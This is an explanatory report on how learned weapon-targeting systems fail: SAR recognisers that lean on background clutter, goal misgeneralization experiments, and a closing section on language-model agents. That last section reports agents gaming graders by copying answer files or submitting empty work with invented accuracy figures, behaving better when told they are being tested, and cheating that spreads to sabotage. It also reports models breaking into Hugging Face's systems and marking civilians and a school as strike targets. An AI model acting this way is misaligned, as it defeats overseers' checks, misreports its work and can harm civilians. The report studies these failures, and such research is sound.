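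The results varied widely between vehicles. The network correctly classified 99% of the images of the ZSU, an anti-aircraft gun, from the vehicle alone. For the BTR-70, a personnel carrier, it classified 6% correctly from the vehicle alone and 70% from the clutter alone. It classified 97% of the images of the ZIL truck correctly from the clutter alone, but Belloni and colleagues suspect it may output "ZIL" whenever its confidence is low.

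These numbers are hard to interpret because the network had not been trained on images with an area blacked out. Its accuracy on the BTR-70 fell from 70% with only the clutter visible to 29% with the shadow visible too, although the extra information should not have hurt. A fairer test is to replace the ground with different ground. Shaya reports that Geng and colleagues did this with MSTAR's test images and found that accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

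Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much each region contributes to the network's answer. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter, and the winnings are the score the network gives to the correct answer. If $N$ is the set of regions and $v(S)$ is the score when the network sees only the regions in $S$, the contribution of region $i$ is

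$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

This is the average amount that region $i$ adds to the score over every possible order of uncovering the regions. Suppose there are only two regions, the clutter and the vehicle, and the score is 0 with both hidden, 2 with only the clutter visible, 4 with only the vehicle visible and 9 with both visible. The clutter adds 2 if it is uncovered first and 5 if second, so its contribution is 3.5. The vehicle adds 4 if first and 7 if second, so its contribution is 5.5. The clutter's share of the total is 39%.

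Li and colleagues calculated these shares for eight networks. The clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four of the networks it was larger than the vehicle's. The network with the highest MSTAR test accuracy (98.2%) also relied most on clutter, so choosing a network by its accuracy would have selected that one.

Li and colleagues also found that one of the cues was how much brighter the vehicle was than the ground. Each type of vehicle had a characteristic brightness ratio, which was about the same in the training and test images. They then changed the brightness of the ground at random, so that the vehicle was always between about 3.5 and 5 times as bright as its surroundings, whatever its type. This made the networks rely less on clutter, but the larger ones still used it, apparently because they could recognise its texture.

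The problem is older than the deep networks in these studies. Shaya traces it to papers by Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, which showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using clutter that was identical in the training and test images. Both teams warned that such scores might not carry over to real conditions. Researchers kept using MSTAR, and some rediscovered the problem. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, called it "previously overlooked". They trained two networks on MSTAR images with different amounts of background and found that accuracy was highest when the images showed little more than the vehicle.

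### Moving to new ground

Relying on the background does no harm as long as the background stays the same. In a harder test in ATRNet-STAR, networks train on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and then have to recognise vehicles in the city, the factory and the woodland. The table lists Shaya's results for this test below those for the standard tests.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Only the square around the vehicle | Guessing |
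|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard test | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, held-out images from the two training scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, three new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On whole images, accuracy falls from 96.8% in familiar scenes to 22.8% in new ones. A network that sees only the ground scores 6.9% in new scenes, so what the networks learned about the ground is nearly useless there. The ground also misleads them, since accuracy in new scenes rises to 30.8% when Shaya hides everything outside the square around the vehicle.

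But accuracy still falls by 64 percentage points when the networks are given only the square, compared with 74 when they are given the whole image, so the ground outside the square accounts for a small part of the failure. This probably understates the effect of the background, because the square is 80 pixels on each side and the box around a typical vehicle is about 45, which means more than two-thirds of the "vehicle only" image is still ground.

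The same objection applies to the high vehicle-only score on MSTAR, but there is other evidence that networks can learn to recognise vehicles without the background, at least when the vehicles were imaged on familiar ground. Shaya cites a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing, who cut out MSTAR vehicles along their outlines and reported 97.2% accuracy from the vehicle alone.

The vehicles themselves also look different in new scenes. Liu and colleagues explain that buildings and trees can block the radar beam or add their own echoes to the vehicle's. Even a network that ignored the ground completely would still have trouble with a truck under a tree. This fits Shaya's results for woodland, where hiding the surroundings helped least, raising accuracy only from 20.0% to 23.9%.

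The fall may also be somewhat exaggerated. The 96.8% score comes from images that Shaya held back from the training scenes. Many of these probably had near-copies among the training images, so the network might have scored lower on a new patch of sandstone.

Other networks also do badly in new scenes. Liu and colleagues tested ten, whose accuracy ranged from 12.9% to 33.6%. The most accurate one was also trained to separate the vehicle from its surroundings. In a different test, networks had to find the vehicles as well as name them. YOLOv8 scored 86.1 out of 100 in the standard version of this test and 26.2 in new scenes. It is a newer relative of YOLOv5, the network reportedly on board Russia's V2U drone. The V2U's network probably works on camera pictures, so its score could drop by more or less than YOLOv8's.

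### Does training on more radar images help?

ConvNeXt-Small was first trained on ordinary photographs, before Shaya trained it on radar images. A network that started with radar images might rely more on the vehicle. Shaya therefore repeated the tests with SARATR-X, which its developers had first trained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images.

SARATR-X scored 99.1% on whole MSTAR images, no better than ConvNeXt. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2%, about 6 points more than ConvNeXt. On ATRNet-STAR with the vehicle removed, it scored about 4 points more. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more, and suggests that training it to fill in hidden parts of radar images may have led it to learn a lot about the texture of terrain, but has not tested this explanation.

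The conclusion is plausible but goes a little further than the evidence. A network that is better at using the ground when it sees nothing else might still ignore the ground when a vehicle is visible. In new scenes, hiding the surroundings helped the two networks by similar amounts, 9 points for SARATR-X and 8 for ConvNeXt. The results show more clearly that pretraining on radar images doesn't solve the problem, since SARATR-X got only 16.8% of whole images right in new scenes.

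Another approach is to change how the network learns. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) describes a method that separates a vehicle from background clutter without needing people to draw the vehicle's outline, and reports better results than earlier methods on MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR.

### When the angle changes

A new viewing angle can reduce accuracy as much as new ground. In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on the same number of images per vehicle type but varied the radar's downward viewing angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

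The viewing angle can also become a shortcut. Shaya trained networks on images from 15 and 60 degrees, but left out the 60-degree images for ten of the 40 vehicle types. At 60 degrees, the networks recognised those ten types only 9.0% of the time, while networks trained without any 60-degree images recognised them 22.4% of the time. Almost nine times out of ten, the first networks mistook one of the ten types for one of the other thirty. They had apparently learned to classify a vehicle seen from 60 degrees as one of the thirty types that appeared at that angle in training.

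Armies' image collections have gaps of this kind. An army can photograph its own trucks from every angle but may have only a few pictures of an enemy's launchers. A recogniser trained on both may label an enemy launcher seen from an unfamiliar angle as a friendly truck. Adding more pictures of the trucks could make this mistake more likely.

### What happened in military trials?

The best-known failure in a military test also involved a change of angle. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, about an experimental target recogniser. The recogniser first used data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When it received data from a different sensor, used to search for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps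 25% of the time. Simpson was more worried that it was "confidently wrong", because it reported 90% confidence. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

The 25% is close to Shaya's 26% for the largest change of angle, probably by coincidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once in the Air Force's test, and Simpson did not say how many images it included or what the recogniser had relied on. His account is good evidence that a military recogniser can fail badly under new conditions without any sign of uncertainty, but it is not evidence that this one had learned to recognise the background.

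Later accounts can make the test sound more like combat than it was. Military Times wrote that the recogniser scored about 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson had described an experimental program and a change of sensor and angle.

The US Army reported a more encouraging trial in November 2025. Major General Patrick Ellis, commander of the 4th Infantry Division, told reporters that his soldiers had spent a week training AI models to recognise old vehicles on a firing range (Breaking Defense, 2025). When the software identified a vehicle as a tank, it triggered a request for artillery fire. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*, Ellis said the system performed well on single targets and that later tests would involve several at once.

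Nothing in these reports suggests that the Army's software relied on the background. But if the soldiers trained and tested it on the same wrecks in the same places, the trial could not have revealed such a shortcut, because each wreck would have had the same ground around it in training and testing, much like a vehicle in MSTAR.

The benchmark percentages don't carry over directly to weapons. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides the job into finding possible targets in a large image and then classifying them. MSTAR's standard test covers only classification, and every image in it contains one of ten known vehicles. A weapon's task is harder because it must also handle empty fields, farm machinery and vehicles that were not in its training data. However, its developers may have far more varied images than the public datasets contain. The Army could get some evidence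 of whether its own software relies on the background by towing the wrecks to another part of the range and repeating the trial.

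## Can a learned system capably pursue the wrong goal?

Learned agents in video games and simulated mazes have kept their skills in new surroundings but used them to pursue the wrong goal. Nobody has publicly documented a weapon doing the same. The radar neural networks that relied on the ground to identify vehicles mostly became less accurate when the ground changed, which is closer to a capability failure.

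### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiments that produced this failure in trained networks. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. A program generates the levels, so an agent has to learn general jumping and dodging skills rather than memorise a series of moves.

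Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 video game levels in which the coin always stood at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still jumped and dodged well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but in every training level the agents earned the same points whether they were pursuing the coin or just going right. The experiment has become a standard illustration of goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain how an AI model can become misaligned.

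The agents did sometimes pick up a coin on the way. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent scored almost the same with an invisible coin, so it had mostly been running into coins by accident.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall. They made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it and kept going all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. Anyone who inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop there.

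More varied training greatly reduced the error. When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents went for the coin far more often, and a larger share helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. Varied training helped less in a maze experiment, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner. The agent kept heading for the corner even when they scattered the cheese around that area in training, and this tendency weakened only when the area was quite large.

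In another of their games, an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. A weapon trained where targets were hard to find could pick up a similar habit and keep searching for more launchers while the ones it had already found drove away.

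### What counts as the wrong goal?

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by the path $\tau$ that a policy takes through a new environment. They compare two explanations of that path. Either the policy is an "agent" that is trying to earn some reward $R$, or it is a "device" $d$, a fixed set of responses with no aim. The probability of the path under each explanation is

$$p_{agt}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \quad\text{and}\quad p_{dev}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

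where $\eta$ is how plausible each reward or device was beforehand. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{agt}(\tau)$ is on average larger than $p_{dev}(\tau)$.

Langosco and colleagues tested the calculation on scripted paths across a small grid. Some paths led straight to where the goal had been before it moved, and the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that these came from an agent. Others wandered at random unless they crossed a memorised route, and for these the probability was about 7%. They concede that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so it would be of little use for a real drone.

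Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization covers any kind of learning, not just reinforcement learning. It applies when a system in a new setting does not do the intended task, does some other task well, and could still have done the intended one. They count a system as capable of a task if a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well. They call this account of capability provisional.

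Some weapons meet one definition but not the other. Suppose a drone's camera is too coarse to tell a launcher from a fuel tanker, and the drone reliably flies to any large vehicle at a crossroads because launchers used to park there. It meets Langosco and colleagues' definition because it flies purposefully and hits the wrong things. It does not meet Shah and colleagues' definition because quick retraining could not enable it to recognise a launcher. Shah and colleagues' definition is more useful for weapons because it distinguishes a drone that needs a better camera from one that needs better training scenes.

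### Useless shields and a false guide

In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. Some agents trained only in 25-step games, where monsters were almost always present, so it made sense to prioritize shields. When these agents then played for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

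In this game, the agents created the new situation themselves by defeating the monsters. Agents trained in 100-step games had some practice without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps. An interceptor trained only on the opening minutes of air raids might have the same flaw, and longer exercises might fix it.

The researchers designed that game to produce the failure, but they found another example in an agent that a different team had built. This agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance. In training, a bot that knew the order often went ahead of it, and the agent learned to follow the bot. Shah and colleagues replaced the bot with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed it expertly around the obstacles and lost points at one sphere after another, and did far worse than if it had moved at random.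 It even received its past rewards as part of its input, so it had the information it needed to change course. (An enemy who could imitate the lead aircraft of a drone swarm would have an obvious use for this habit.)

Shah and colleagues point out that they deliberately constructed many of their examples, which therefore give little idea of how common the failure is. The agent that followed the bot is better evidence because nobody built it to fail.

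### Launchers and concrete pads

The same thing could happen in a weapon. In a hypothetical case, an army trains a drone's recogniser to find missile launchers, using 1,000 scenes with one vehicle in each. In the region where the army collected the scenes, launchers nearly always stand on concrete pads and other vehicles hardly ever do. A recogniser that labelled every vehicle on a concrete pad a launcher, and every other vehicle not a launcher, would therefore be right in 990 of the scenes.

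Suppose the recogniser learns the pad rule. It still matches 99% of the training labels, all of which are correct. It should also score about 99% on a held-out test, because the test scenes come from the same region. If the test has only 100 scenes, there is a 37% chance that the two rules agree on all of them, which would give the recogniser a perfect score.

The army now sends the drone to another region, where the two rules agree in only 600 scenes out of 1,000.

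| What the scene shows | Scenes | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| A launcher on a pad | 200 | Strikes it, correctly |
| Another vehicle, not on a pad | 400 | Leaves it alone, correctly |
| Another vehicle on a pad, such as a bus at a depot | 250 | Strikes it, wrongly |
| A launcher on grass or under trees | 150 | Leaves it alone, wrongly |

The drones make 450 strikes, and 250 of them (56%) hit the wrong vehicle. They fly, track and strike perfectly every time, so an officer who checked only whether each drone hit the vehicle it dived at would record 450 successes.

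Whether this meets Shah and colleagues' definition depends on what else the recogniser learned. If a few dozen pictures of launchers on grass would be enough to correct it, the drone was capable of finding launchers but targeted pads instead. If the recogniser never learned to tell a launcher from a bus, the error is a capability failure, even though the drone hits the same buses.

The pad rule passes the test only because launchers and pads almost always appeared together, so the good score can be explained without deception. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as AI systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong goal may behave well when that serves its goal.

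### Why training can settle on the wrong goal

The ten scenes in which the rules disagree do count against the pad rule in training, but perhaps not by enough. In practice, reinforcement learning stops at a policy that is close to the best possible one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that if situations in which the right and wrong goals call for different decisions are rare enough, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can be close enough to the best for training to stop there. Suppose a drone scores 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. A policy that follows the pad rule averages 0.99, so training that accepts anything within 0.01 of a perfect score may settle on it.

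The theorem shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, a large difference appeared when 2% of levels distinguished the two goals, so 1% might be enough for the drone. But 2% of CoinRun's 100,000 levels is about 2,000, and the army has only ten such scenes. A network could memorise ten scenes as exceptions and keep the pad rule for everything else.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to change which situations the agent practises in. They use regret, the amount by which a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible policy in a situation $\theta$:

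$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the reward a policy earns on average. A second program looks for situations in which the agent's regret is high and trains it on those. The pad rule has a regret of 0 when there is a launcher on the pad and 1 when there is a bus, so the program would keep producing buses on pads until the agent stopped attacking them.

If training keeps regret below some small amount in the worst situation, the agent's average regret will also stay below that amount in any mixture of situations the simulator can produce. Current methods do not fully achieve this. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, these methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than ordinary training did, but still sometimes failed. The guarantee also depends on the simulator producing situations that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one,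 and rewarding them correctly. For example, if its designers did not include the possibility of a bus on a concrete pad, the search cannot find that situation.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a proof for a harder case, in which two goals have exactly the same best policies in every training situation but lead to very different behaviour in some other situation. A training method that may return any highly capable agent with the best training performance can then return one with the wrong goal. If the two rules had agreed in all 1,000 of the army's scenes, more practice on those scenes would not have helped.

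These proofs do not predict which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and 96 then trained again with a separately chosen object. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

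The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, even though nothing in training had taught them to choose between two objects. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent. For the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice 89.73% of the time. An agent outside its training conditions can thus have something like a stable set of preferences that nobody chose.

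Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour, but designers cannot rely on that. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem, which shared only the original goal's colour, 89% of the time.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first round of training survived the second, even when the object used in the second round lacked the preferred feature. Similarly, a drone trained to attack radar vans and then retrained to attack launchers might still favour vans when both were present. Results from agents in small mazes are weak evidence about aircraft, but this would be easy to check in a simulator. Brown and Young's model predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. If it also works for more complicated agents, it could help designers decide what to check.

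### Did Soviet dogs attack Soviet tanks?

Branwen suggested the Soviet anti-tank dogs of the Second World War as a true example to replace the legend about tanks and the weather, but historical documents support only part of the dogs' story. In the usual version, the dogs carried explosives on their backs and had learned to find food under diesel-powered Soviet tanks, so in battle they ignored the petrol-powered German ones.

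Szewczyk (2026), in *The Use of Combat Anti-Tank Dogs in the Red Army*, compares German recollections with Soviet military records. Trainers fed the dogs only under tanks or tracked tractors. There is some evidence that dogs blew up Soviet tanks. Szewczyk quotes the German general Erhard Raus, who repeated secondhand reports that dogs fleeing German fire had several times taken shelter under Soviet tanks, which then exploded. In his account, the dogs went there out of fear, not because they were following a smell. Szewczyk gives no example of a dog that chose a Soviet tank because of its fuel.

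The dogs seem to have run back to their handlers more often. Szewczyk reproduces an October 1941 report attributed to a Captain Vinogradsky, though it has no known archive reference. According to the report, as soon as their handlers released them, most of the dogs turned back and tried to jump into the Soviet trenches, which led to six accidents. Nine others ran about the field in confusion, and perhaps four exploded near German tanks.

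The blog Tank Archives, which translates Soviet documents, rejects the diesel story in *Let Slip the Dogs of War* (2014). The post reproduces a report on trials in 1939 and 1940 in which a dog blew up an MS-1, an obsolete petrol-driven tank. It concludes that trainers used old petrol tanks. That may be right, but the report names only the tank that exploded in one trial, not the tanks under which the dogs ate. There is little evidence for either the diesel story or this rebuttal.

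Soviet commanders did worry that the dogs would endanger Soviet tanks. Tank Archives' *Anti-Tank Dog Instructions* (2022) translates rules from 1942 that allowed dogs in an attack only where no Soviet tanks were fighting, and recommended training them with a captured tank. Szewczyk found a 1943 document that bans using dogs alongside friendly tanks altogether. But these rules would make sense even if no dog preferred Soviet tanks, because a dog that has learned to crawl under tanks will not check their markings first.

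A dog that ran under any tank it saw was doing what its trainers had rewarded, so the fault was in the specification, which did not distinguish Soviet tanks from German ones. A dog that hid from gunfire under the nearest tank had stopped doing its task. The dogs would be an example of goal misgeneralization only if they competently sought out Soviet tanks over German ones, and the evidence for that preference is the weakest part of the story. At least one dog did not need the smell of a Soviet tank to attack, since the German officer Hans von Luck recalled a dog that crawled under a German armoured vehicle in the summer of 1941 and blew up.

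### Does a target recogniser have a goal?

A hungry dog wants food whatever its trainers intend, but it is less obvious that an image recogniser, which takes in a picture and returns a label, pursues any goal.

Shah and colleagues cite a program for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, and suggest that one can interpret its goal as detecting rulers. Their definition allows this because it depends only on behaviour. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious about attributing goals to systems trained by supervised learning, because they think capabilities and goals are hard to separate there. In reinforcement learning, they argue, one can separate what an agent has learned about how its world works from the reward it pursues.

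For a recogniser on its own, the word "goal" adds very little. "It has the goal of detecting pads" and "it has learned to label vehicles on pads as launchers" lead to the same prediction for every picture. The word is more useful for the agent in CoinRun. An observer who knows that the agent heads right can predict that it will get over an obstacle in a level that neither has seen. By contrast, if a tree hides the pad, a recogniser does not move to get a better view and just labels the picture it has.

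The drone that carries the recogniser does behave like the agent in CoinRun. If wind blows it off course, it corrects its path, and if the bus pulls away, it follows. Someone who knew that it went after vehicles on pads could predict where it would strike from many starting points, without knowing how its software worked. In Langosco and colleagues' terms, its path looks much more like an agent's than a device's. This would be true even if engineers had written all the steering software by hand and only the recogniser were learned.

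It therefore makes more sense to say that the recogniser has learned the wrong rule and the weapon pursues the wrong goal. Engineers can repair the weapon by retraining the recogniser, without changing the flight software, but they cannot judge the danger by examining only the recogniser. If it runs on an analyst's computer and labels a bus as a launcher, the analyst can look at the picture and disagree. If it runs on a drone with no link to an operator, the drone will attack the bus before anyone can correct the mistake.

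## What do the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 add to the evidence?

AI agents built on language models now game specifications in programming and office work, outside video games and combat simulators. They add less to the evidence about weapons, because much of their cheating relies on things a drone's onboard software lacks, such as access to files and hours to search them.

A language model is a large neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further, often by rewarding it for solving problems whose solutions a program can check. An agent built on a language model receives a written task and runs commands on a computer, using the result of each to choose the next, until it submits its work.

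### Cheating when honest work was possible

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often such agents cheat on tasks they could do honestly. Thaman gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek jobs such as cleaning data, searching server logs and speeding up a program. A grader that the agents could not access recomputed the answers, and Thaman used fixed rules to search the record of each agent's commands for six kinds of exploit.

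OpenAI's o3 had to list certain entries from a large log, which takes about eight steps. It found a file in which the grading software kept the answers, and copied them in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a predictive model and report its accuracy. It read the program that would check its submission. That program never opened the model file, and the agent handed in an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

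The empty file is clearly specification gaming. The log case is more debatable, because o3's list was correct and the task description did not mention the answer file. Thaman counts both as exploits.

The exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and first round of training, had a rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly to imitate good answers, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but the gap appeared in all four families of tasks.

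Thaman also tested chains of steps, each using the results of the one before. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps and rose sharply at five. Thaman attributes the rise to the fifth step being the first that an agent could not check for itself. All 13 models cheated more on harder versions of the tasks (o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%). Closing off the loopholes, for example by hiding the grader's files, cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with no significant loss in the number of tasks solved.

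Those models are now old, and results for newer ones vary widely. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated on cyber tasks in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most did not admit it when asked. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December tests by the safety firm Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%.

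Low rates of specification gaming in tests should be read with some caution, because a model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when the prompt added that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same addition hardly changed its predecessor's rate. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

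In *Coding or Cheating*, Gui (2026) tested models on unseen programming problems after removing every way to look up the answer. Nearly all the models still tried to find it, mostly on the hardest problems, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix. Gui argues that they learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak the answer. If so, the behavior looks more like goal misgeneralization than specification gaming, since the search no longer brings any reward.

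### When cheating spreads

Some experimental evidence supports the claim in the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with exploitable flaws. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals, although they had not been rewarded for any of this.

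Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and gave it hints about how to cheat. Afterwards they put it in unrelated situations, including one where it worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Misconduct rose in the training runs that had learned to cheat and not in those that hadn't. It did not spread when the prompt during training described cheating as acceptable. (Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from such prompts.)

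Jose and Stastny think cheating spreads to other bad behaviour because the model had already linked the two before this training. A drone's flight policy is not trained on text, so it is hard to see what its cheating could spread to. A language model that plans strikes could already have this link, so its cheating could spread.

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies attempts to cheat on the test as a primary cause, although the break-in did not improve the models' scores. It adds that training had reinforced a growing tendency to cheat in complex ways.

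### Picking targets from pictures

Evidence more directly about weapons came in November 2026 from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Its *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports three exercises in which the company tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

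For the first test, Vals AI built a virtual battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists and medics, and asked the models to mark military targets in pictures from almost 200 camera positions. In the second, a model reported whether a drone's camera could see a person. Each "yes" led to a simulated strike, and the model then saw a picture of the casualties. The third used real satellite images of Minab, in Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military complex. An American strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

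Every model marked targets in at least some trials. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 71% of trials with the drone pictures. Describing the task as part of a video game raised the rate from 36% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 6% to 92% for GPT-6 Astra.

These percentages count any target, so a model that correctly marked a tank scores the same as one that marked a medic. Vals AI writes that models "often" targeted civilians, ambulances and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers. The school allows a more exact count, over 32 trials in each condition:

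| Model | Marked the school | Marked it when told the task was a game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 marked the school in only 6% of trials, according to a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов. Достаточно назвать войну игрой*). Antipov adds that a fence had separated the school from the complex for years and the sharper images showed children in a playground.

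None of this is good evidence of gaming. A model that marks a school when asked for military targets has not followed even the literal wording of its instructions, and the models had no score to raise by marking more things.

The numbers reflect both obedience and poor discrimination, which are hard to separate. A model that refuses to answer never marks the school, so OpenAI's zeros may come from refusals rather than from recognising schools. That would explain why the zeros disappeared once the prompt mentioned a game. Differences in willingness might also explain some of the gap between Opus 5.5 and its predecessor.

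The second exercise mostly shows models doing what the user asked, against what at least some of their makers wanted, which is usually called misuse. Antipov reports that in one run Opus 5.5 stopped only after eight of its sightings had led to strikes, with children and a surrendering soldier among the victims. In another run, GPT-6 Astra continued through all 30 locations and received a picture of the aftermath after 20 of its reports. Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote in its reasoning that people were lying on the ground, then continued, "Must not overthink safety." Anthropic told TechCrunch that the examples broke its rules.

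Vals AI did not measure how accurately the models would pick targets in a real weapon or ask them to decide on strikes. It considers general-purpose models impractical for live targeting at present because they respond too slowly and need too much computing power to run on board.

Its greater concern is that somebody will use commercial models to label large amounts of battlefield footage to train other weapons. This could turn a discrimination error into a faulty specification, much like the decoys mislabelled as launchers. If a commercial model marked ambulances as targets in thousands of frames, a small recogniser trained on those labels could keep sending drones after ambulances long after the commercial model was corrected.

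### What carries over to weapons

*It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) treats OpenAI's break-in and AI-guided drones as parts of the same danger. Whether they are depends on which part of a weapon one considers.

Language-model agents and some weapon software can both be trained by reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reinforcement, and so did the agents with no language model that found loopholes in simulated combat. The comparison applies to flight policies and planners, but not to software that recognises targets.

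The evidence about written instructions also applies to any weapon that takes orders in words, and at least one such weapon has already been tested. TechSpot reports that in a California test, the startup Scout AI typed a command to a model with more than 100 billion parameters. The model planned the mission and passed parts of it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and a drone, which found and destroyed the target.

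An army may not be able to make such a system safe by writing rules for it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a short constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. They then rewarded it for cheating on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat despite the rule. Adding a reward for obeying the constitution did not reduce the cheating, although training on the constitution still had some effect on a different kind of task.

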